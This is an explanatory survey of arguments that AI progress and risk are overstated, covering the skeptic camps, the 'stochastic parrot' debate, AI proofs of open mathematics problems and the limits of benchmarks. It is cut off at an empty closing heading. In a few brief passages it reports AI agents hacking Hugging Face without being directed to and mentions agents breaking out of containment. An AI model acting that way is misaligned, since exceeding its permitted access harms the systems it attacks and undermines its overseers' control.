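# Arguments that AI progress and its risks are overstated, and the case for disengaging from AI

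## What the skeptics and the refusers claim, and how the claims differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with human thinking. John McCarthy coined the term for a summer research project at Dartmouth in 1956. The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people now apply it to chess programs, translation software, recommendation systems, tools that predict the shape of proteins, and chatbots. People have doubted the field almost since it began. Critical reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973 contrasted the great enthusiasm for AI with its meager results, and funders in both countries cut back. Today some critics hold that AI's abilities, benefits or dangers are exaggerated, some advise against using or building it at all, and some do both.

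Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model to predict what comes next in a passage of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. They then train it further by rewarding useful answers, sound reasoning and finished tasks. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Researchers compare systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Many of these tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result, as with a formal proof or code that comes with tests.

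Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In many forecasts, it arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its makers and users did not want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

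People disagree about what counts as misalignment. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such tests.

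### Four questions

Public argument about AI constantly mixes up four questions: how capable it is, how much good it will do, how likely it is to cause catastrophe, and what anyone should do about it. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a political left that treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. The mockery rests on the claim that AI works badly, and the hatred on the claim that it does harm. Ignoring AI assumes that it needs no attention, which is hard to reconcile with hating it.

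In 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided AI skeptics into one camp that thinks AI is real and dangerous and another that thinks it is fake and bad. Riley (2024), himself a skeptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that the second camp described hardly anyone he knew. Teachers who oppose AI in schools, for instance, worry because it works well enough to tempt students to avoid the effort that school is meant to require.

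Each of the first three questions has its own kind of skeptic. Capability skeptics think AI systems can do less than people claim, or will soon stop improving. Benefit skeptics think the economic and social gains will be smaller or slower than promised. Risk skeptics think people exaggerate the danger of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The fourth question is about conduct. Disengagement means choosing not to use, buy, adopt or build AI, and refusal means disengaging on principle and stating the reasons publicly.

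A person can hold any one of the three skepticisms without the others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, so they can expect very able AI and still expect slow benefits. Low ability also does not imply safety. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fears present systems because people are giving them power even though they are unreliable.

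Answering the first three questions doesn't settle the fourth, because those answers only describe the world. Advice also requires a judgment about what matters and an estimate of what following the advice would change. For example, two researchers with much the same fear of AI made opposite choices about where to work. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

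Doubters also disagree about what to do. Marcus, who distrusts language models and does not worry much about extinction, calls for a boycott. LeCun does not worry about extinction at all and regards language models as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), but he opposes slowing AI down. Their views of the risks also differ, because Marcus takes seriously some catastrophes short of extinction, such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, while LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable".

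People can also resist AI without being skeptical of its abilities. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype does harm by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry and by removing decisions about AI's direction from democratic control. This argument doesn't depend on whether the hype is accurate, so a reader could accept every claim the companies make about AI's abilities and still follow Green's advice to organize against them.

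A finding about what AI can do, or about its effect on wages, weakens the case for disengaging only if that case depends on the opposite being true. New mathematical proofs from AI count against someone who refuses to use it because they think it does not work, but they do not weaken Green's argument.

### Who holds what

The best-known skeptics and refusers give different answers. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not a separate species. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI takeover is science fiction and that progress will be gradual, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. But he has also warned that the AI labs face a bursting bubble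 unless they raise their prices, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject both those who predict that AI will bring doom and those who predict that it will bring abundance. They argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. The passage comes from their book and is quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), a reading list for anxious readers that they published with Decca Muldowney. Bender (2026) has urged people to leave the "middle ground" for firm resistance. The education writer Audrey Watters, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), denies that AI works as advertised and that anyone must accept it. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues have pressed universities to resist the uncritical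 adoption of AI.

Campaigners for a pause want to stop AI because they believe it is powerful. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill to that effect with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, argued that the industry's leaders admit they are building something dangerous that they cannot control. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill as too broad.

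| | How able is AI? | How much good will it do? | How likely is catastrophe? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Improving quickly, weaker on open-ended work | Much, but slowly | Manageable through resilience; they reject a sudden takeoff | Adopt it, reform institutions, build defenses |
| Marcus | Often impressive, never reliable | Doubtful on present designs | Extinction very unlikely, lesser catastrophes a real risk | Boycott; pause until systems are trustworthy |
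| LeCun | Language models a dead end, other designs promising | Warns of a bubble around today's labs | "Zero concerns" | Keep building, by other methods |
| Bender and Hanna | No single technology answers to the name "AI" | The promises are hype | An industry myth | Resist firmly |
| Guest and colleagues | Far less than the marketing implies | Harms learning and research | Not central to their case | Universities should reject uncritical adoption |
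| Watters | Does not work as advertised | A major societal problem | Vastly exaggerated | Refuse |
| Campaigners for a pause | Great, and heading past human control | Some would let narrow tools continue | High enough to justify a halt | Stop or pause advanced development |

The bottom row explains much of the public confusion. A campaigner for a pause and a refuser such as Watters may both want a data center stopped, and newspapers may call both of them critics of AI. But the campaigner relies on premises that capability skeptics and risk skeptics deny. If AI proved to be weak, the campaigner would no longer have a reason to seek a pause, while Watters would have another reason to refuse AI.

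### Where the disagreement over danger lies

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify the premises that divide people on AI risk. They studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show about technology and science, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions that guests drew about AI's risks, along with the premises behind them. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer.

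The method sorts premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations (claims about what is desirable). It then compares an optimist's chain of reasoning with a pessimist's to find claims that cannot both be true. Some of these conflicts follow from others, so the method also identifies the root conflicts, which would remain even if the others were resolved.

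LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree on what current systems can do. Their disagreement is about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the historical pattern in which countermeasures follow breakthroughs applies where there is no second chance.

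The wider results look similar. Across about 7,500 pairs that disagreed about existential risk, causal claims made up 40.1% of the root clashes and forecasts 25.7%, both well above their shares of the premises (28.6% and 10.7%). Present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the clashes, and evaluations made up 11.1% of the clashes. In arguments over jobs, forecasts accounted for 47.8% of the clashes. Value disputes were more common in arguments over AI companions, where guests disagreed about what a good human connection is, but that sample was small and the excess was not statistically significant.

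The finding is useful but narrow. Language models did both the extraction and the sorting; two human reviewers checked 200 extracted chains and had no reservations about 196. The speakers are all guests of a single host. Watters's flat denial that AI works as advertised is a dispute about present fact. The study found such disputes to be underrepresented, but a sample with more refusers might have produced more of them. Most importantly, Koçak and colleagues compared views on the third question, how serious the risks are. Their low figure for values is weak evidence about the fourth, how much danger, dependence or corporate power is tolerable.

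### The two-axis chart

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which maps views of AI on two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of the technology: regulation, professional norms and slow organizations.

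Technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove all bottlenecks, is high on the first axis and low on the second. Kapoor and colleagues place many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower AI progress as the main route to safety. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. STABL is meant to be high on both axes. In medicine, for example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and someone in the opposite corner answers that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Under STABL, the next question is how to make the trials faster without making them unsafe.

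The chart clarifies the second question, since it separates belief in the technology from belief that its effects will come quickly. But it has no axis for catastrophic risk or for refusal, so an executive racing toward superintelligence and a senator trying to outlaw it can appear in the same corner. The authors discuss risk only in the accompanying text, where they favor a broad set of defenses over reliance on alignment alone.

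The authors' categories fit refusers less well. The closest one is people who protect existing structures, and the authors warn that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, citing resistance to self-driving cars. That is a fair criticism of some opposition to AI, but Green and Watters are not defending the status quo. Green wants a different distribution of power, and Watters objects to the word "normal" because it makes one path of technical development look inevitable.

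### Four ways to disengage

Personal non-use is the simplest form of refusal to state, but it is hard to define. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, recalls that the journalist A.J. Jacobs tried to live without AI for 48 hours and gave up email, because machine learning filters the spam, then began to worry about the electricity and water supply. Karpf objects that a single label now covers mundine software, the newest systems and things that do not exist, which benefits the industry. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, extend this complaint to protest, arguing that opposing "AI" as one thing reinforces the hype because it is unclear what the term refers to. A workable abstention therefore has to specify which AI it covers. Marcus's boycott covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, but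 not search engines or route planners. It also has a condition for ending, so it is a demand on the companies as well as a private choice.

An institution that refuses to use AI binds people who may not share its reasons. When a university keeps chatbots out of its courses, students and staff who want to use them must comply. The institution should therefore justify its decision to them, which a person who avoids AI individually does not have to do.

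Far fewer people can decline to build AI, chiefly researchers, engineers and investors. Coxon's resignation is an example. LeCun also turned away from language models, but his departure from Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, doesn't count because he left to build "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen in their surroundings, which he thought were the better technology.

A collective halt uses law or treaty to stop everyone, including those who object. According to a commentator quoted by Marcus, the Sanders-Casar bill would pause all AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violators with 20 years in prison. Sanders called for a global pause, but Marcus objected that the bill itself was permanent and unilateral and would leave the country behind. He preferred Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would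 allow narrow or less advanced tools to continue. Developers could build more capable general systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems.

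## The argument that AI imitates without understanding

The best-known argument for capability skepticism is that language models learn patterns in text without understanding what the text is about. The argument holds that a system without understanding will fail when a problem looks unlike its training data. Bigger models trained on more text will have the same flaw because they are still matching patterns, so progress by this route will reach a limit.

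The argument combines a philosophical claim, that pattern-matching cannot amount to understanding, with a prediction that models will keep failing on unfamiliar problems as they grow. People can check the prediction year by year, but the claim depends on what "understanding" means. Understanding and the ability to solve problems don't always go together. A machine might solve every problem anyone gave it without understanding any of them, and plenty of people who understand arithmetic still get their sums wrong.

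### The octopus, the parrot and the wall

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller set out the philosophical claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. They reasoned that a model trained on text alone has no way to learn meaning, because text doesn't contain the speaker's intention. They imagined two people stranded on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

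Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals", and it could not complete the sum. They argued that no model of pure text could solve the problem. GPT-3 disproved that forecast within the year. OpenAI had also trained it only to predict text, and in tests the company published in 2020, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper dealt with other matters, including the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the web, and readers' readiness to see intention in fluent prose. They also asked what anyone would learn from a model that manipulated words well enough to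 cheat its way through a test of understanding, so they had already declined to treat test scores as settling whether a model understands. Many people who later borrowed the phrase meant that such a model could never do anything hard, which is easier to refute.

Marcus made the prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning, the technique behind language models, trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its size, data and computing power grow. Marcus replied that this finding measured how well models guess words, not how well they comprehend them. He added that bigger models had gained little in truthfulness or common sense, and that the field might already be nearing diminishing returns. He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks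 with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues made the prediction more precise in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and almost never succeeded with longer numbers. They argued that the model was reproducing fragments of calculations from its training data and had not learned the procedure. They also pointed out that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a hundred steps correctly 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 tries.

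In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna brought the argument to general readers and called chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Their main target was the industry's hype, and the claim about understanding helped them attack it, because someone who thinks a chatbot extrudes text has little reason to fear its mind or pay for its advice. But the argument already looked weak as a forecast. Harvard's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025) describes a graduate course in applied mathematics that Michael Brenner taught in fall 2023, when AI could solve 30 to 50% of the problems from the first three weeks. "Everything had changed" when he taught it again in spring 2025.

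### Apple's puzzles

The argument got its most widely discussed experimental support in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Because a model might have seen the answers to published mathematics tests in training, the researchers used four puzzles instead. They could make each puzzle gradually harder and check every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks.

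On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain puzzle size neither kind solved any. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river crossing that needs only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river crossings. If models only imitate, they should fail on puzzles with few published examples.

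Rebuttals came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written partly in jest that listed Claude as a co-author, Alex Lawsen objected that the test penalized models for reaching their output limits. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767, more than the models could print. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote one that worked. He also noticed that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so Apple's scoring had marked models down for not solving them.

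Both objections are sound, but neither explains the whole result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at ten disks, where the list of moves fits within the limit, and the river crossings went wrong with three pairs, which is solvable. Compounding errors explain more of the pattern. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will finish the ten-disk tower in 36% of attempts, and at 99% it will finish about once in 29,000. A small error rate is therefore enough to make accuracy fall sharply as the puzzle gets longer, and a person working without paper would fail in the same way. The experiment showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure unaided. It was much weaker evidence that they did not reason, or that their successors would fail at the same point.

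### Open problems as a test

Unsolved problems in mathematics test the prediction better than puzzles do, because there is no published answer for a model to copy. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi recalls that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics. By mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In September 2026 an OpenAI model settled a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. People and AI both made crucial contributions, and the credit was disputed.

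On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported that the release fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. 42% came with complete versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

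One of the October papers concerned the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of *s*. The function's zeros determine how far the count of primes below a number *x* can stray from a smooth estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which would limit the error to roughly *x*^(1/2). Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip where they might lie. OpenAI's model proved that none has real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10²⁴, that allows an error of up to around 10²¹, whereas Riemann's conjecture would allow around 10¹². The mathematician Tim Santens wrote for Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

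Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of Riemann's full conjecture. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for the certification. Experts had long since vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, accepted every step, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann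 Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, with at most four in a single year. The count of 32 includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by brute search, made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI does not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, as some suspect.

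These results refute the prediction in its simplest form. A system that fails whenever a problem is unlike its training data should solve almost no open problems, and this one solved hundreds. A defender can still answer that the pieces of each proof were in the training data and the model only recombined them. Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, argued along these lines that the mathematical results of summer 2026 were less novel than they looked. They have a point about Navier-Stokes, since the solution builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered.

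The October papers contain evidence on both sides. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, turned up in the solutions to two very different problems. That is recombination, but Sauer also called the solutions "deeply creative". The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems have no fast approximate solution better than those already known. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward proving it for much of her career. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she described the proof's central device as "a completely new bizarre code". If recombination covers all of this, it also covers most human mathematics, and calling the model's work imitation doesn't help predict what a model will be unable to do.

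### What Marcus answers

Marcus accepts the Riemann result and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing", but disputes what people infer from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work over months, and doubts current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), fits this. He started in an easier mathematical setting, then steered toward one that might let him combine two ideas. He says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude.

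Human guidance explains much less of the October results. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The zeta-function paper is an exception, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it. People also chose the problems, but choosing a problem that everyone has failed to solve for decades contributes little to solving it.

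Marcus had a different complaint about the October release. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he wrote that nobody outside the company knew the procedure, the architecture, the training or the failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system was a step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI has now reported how many problems it tried, and by Leech and colleagues' account the 372 came from about 4,000, a rate of roughly 9%. The rest of the complaint stands, because only ten proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and the training remains undisclosed. This secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about other fields, but it doesn't weaken a proof that anyone can check.

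His most important reply concerns verification. Lean immediately checks whether a step is valid, and Mathlib provides two million lines of mathematics to build on. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other domains, and so far they have. Because errors compound, no system with even a tiny rate of uncorrected mistakes could write 17 million valid lines, but a system can go back and fix the mistakes a checker finds.

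It is less clear how much the models rely on the checker while they search. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results from its Astra model, it said that the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and the model translated the proofs into Lean only afterward. In the October release, at least a fifth of the problems had full solutions but no complete Lean version. So these models can find long, correct arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. Automatic checking may still have been essential in training, where it identifies which attempts to reward, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough to settle this.

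The Unique Games paper illustrates Marcus's point. Its proof has a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the text almost impossible to read without AI help and the citations often irrelevant. The model got the proof right, which a program could check, but did poorly on the writing and citations, which only a reader could judge. Its weaker results on paid and open-ended work suggest that the same gap exists outside mathematics.

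The physicist Adam Frank goes further in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He argues that mathematics, like chess, has formal rules that were always going to suit machines, while the rest of science depends on experiments whose results no one can deduce. He is right about experiments, but the comparison with chess is weaker. Programs have applied the rules of logic since the 1950s without coming close to settling the Riemann hypothesis, because the rules permit an astronomical number of steps and give no guidance on which are worth taking. Marcus draws a similar parallel with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. But Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and answer letters, so in this case the special-purpose component is the checker.

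### Moving the goalposts

Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, describes such replies in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* as part of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics name a feat that would change their minds, watch AI perform it, declare that no one ever doubted it would, and name another. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Clay Millennium Problems. He includes himself among those who were wrong.

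The charge is fair against anyone who doesn't become less confident as AI passes the tests. But there can be good reasons to replace a test. People once took chess as a mark of general intelligence, and Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, recalls that Deep Blue ended that belief and that machines won at Go within twenty years. Deep Blue showed that chess measured something narrower than people had supposed. It is hard to tell an honest revision from an excuse, but it helps if the skeptic has written the test down beforehand.

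Marcus has done this more than most. In May 2022 he listed five things he doubted AI would do by 2029, and offered to bet on them. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's models have come close by doing this for many of their own proofs. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and proving theorems doesn't show that AI can do that.

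The forecast of a wall has held up less well. If it meant that deep learning was close to its limit, it was wrong by a wide margin. Marcus can fairly say that developers did more than scale up. They added training by reward, and they connected neural networks to symbolic tools such as Lean, much as he had urged. But this supports his advice about hybrids more than it supports his title, since the systems that wrote the proofs are still deep learning. He can still defend a narrower forecast, that these systems will stay unreliable wherever nothing checks their work. That claim is serious and has some evidence behind it, but it implies much less about where progress will stop.

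Some doubters have changed their minds. The mathematician Masoud Kamgarpour told ABC News Australia in October 2026 that he had been wrong to call AI hype.

### Whether a model understands

People who hold only the philosophical claim need not make such a concession. The philosopher John Searle gave the claim its classic form in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in answer to the ones that come in. Searle assumes that the man's answers are perfect and that he still understands nothing, so no test score, however high, can count against the claim. Bender and Koller's definition has the same effect. If meaning requires an intention to communicate and the model has none, it can prove any number of theorems without understanding any of them.

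Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, reject this. They think understanding something means being able to draw consequences from it, apply it to new cases and notice when it fails. Understanding then comes in degrees and may be patchy, so a model could understand number theory but little about working in a kitchen. On this view, the results of 2026 are direct evidence of understanding. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, avoid the dispute by treating AI as a range of tools for complex cognitive tasks, a description both sides can accept.

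Research on the internal workings of models can test one part of the parrot picture, the idea that a text predictor has no model of what its text is about. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could still tell from its internal activity which squares held which pieces, and when they altered that internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Othello is a very simple world, and the result would not have persuaded Searle. But the network had learned something about the game itself, which counts against the inference that a model trained only on sequences learns only about sequences.

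Beyond that point, the two sides can disagree about the same event. While struggling with the Unique Games paper, Moshkovitz asked Astra, the OpenAI model, what one of the proof's devices was supposed to achieve. Astra answered by combining claims from across the paper. A functionalist would say that Astra had understood something. On Bender's account, Moshkovitz supplied the understanding herself when she read the answer, and no answer from Astra, however good, could have shown otherwise.

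## The argument that test scores overstate what AI can do at work

Some capability skeptics focus on jobs rather than on whether AI understands. They point out that AI companies announce high benchmark scores for models that fail at much of the work people do for pay. They conclude that the scores exaggerate what AI can do, and that nobody should forecast the end of office work from rising scores. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says he is not an AI skeptic but thinks the public misreads benchmark gains as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs.

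Companies encourage people to treat test scores as evidence of what AI can do at work. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, it reported "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". Its evidence was a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, where Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and an earlier model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Whether such a score predicts performance in an office depends on the test's design.

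### How a score can mislead

If a test question, or a close copy, appears in the text a model trains on, the model can recall the answer, and its score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination, and they check for it by writing new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote more than a thousand arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a public set that had been online since 2021. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about as well on both sets. So contamination inflates some scores, but it doesn't explain why the best models score highly, and it can't explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

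Scores can also rise without any leak, because developers train models on tasks that resemble the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT.

The choice of tasks is a deeper problem. Benchmark makers need to score many answers quickly and consistently, so they favor tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest to train models on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If models improve fastest where scoring is easiest, average benchmark scores will overstate their ability on the average job.

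Even tests built from real jobs can have this bias. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested three models on 322 jobs that its freelancers had already completed. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, Upwork kept only fixed-price contracts with a clearly defined scope and left out open-ended and complex work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to official lists of what American workers do and found that they cover only 924 of 18,797 tasks. The benchmarks reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the uneven coverage fits what Epoch AI found.

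### Why passing the bar exam doesn't make a lawyer

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to judge. The bar exam, which American lawyers must usually pass before they can practice, shows how a test can have construct validity for people but not for models.

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez later found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed once. GPT-4's score was still a pass, but he estimated that it ranked at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays.

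Even if no question had leaked and the score was exactly right, the exam would cover only part of a lawyer's work. The version most states used then had 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays, and two exercises in drafting a document from a supplied file. Each question gives the candidate the facts and contains a legal issue to find. A real client may bring a box of papers without knowing which ones matter. The lawyer has to ask about what the client left out, look up the current law, keep track of deadlines, and decide whether a lawsuit is worth bringing. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The exam would not have revealed this problem, because it doesn't ask candidates to find cases.

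The exam works fairly well for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who has learned that much law will usually have spent three years in law school, be able to phone a client, and know when to ask a colleague. A model can know the law without having these other abilities, so the same score is weaker evidence that it can do a lawyer's job. Even for people, the exam only sets a minimum, and new lawyers usually start under supervision.

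Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 realistic tax cases, includes a small example of what exams miss. A client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. That answer would have earned full marks on an exam limited to her question, but it did not mention that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or was delayed.

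Newer benchmarks are closer to real work. One in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* tests agents on tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting that would take hours, and the top model scores 75.5%. But experts still write the tasks in advance, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the task is.

### Paid freelance projects

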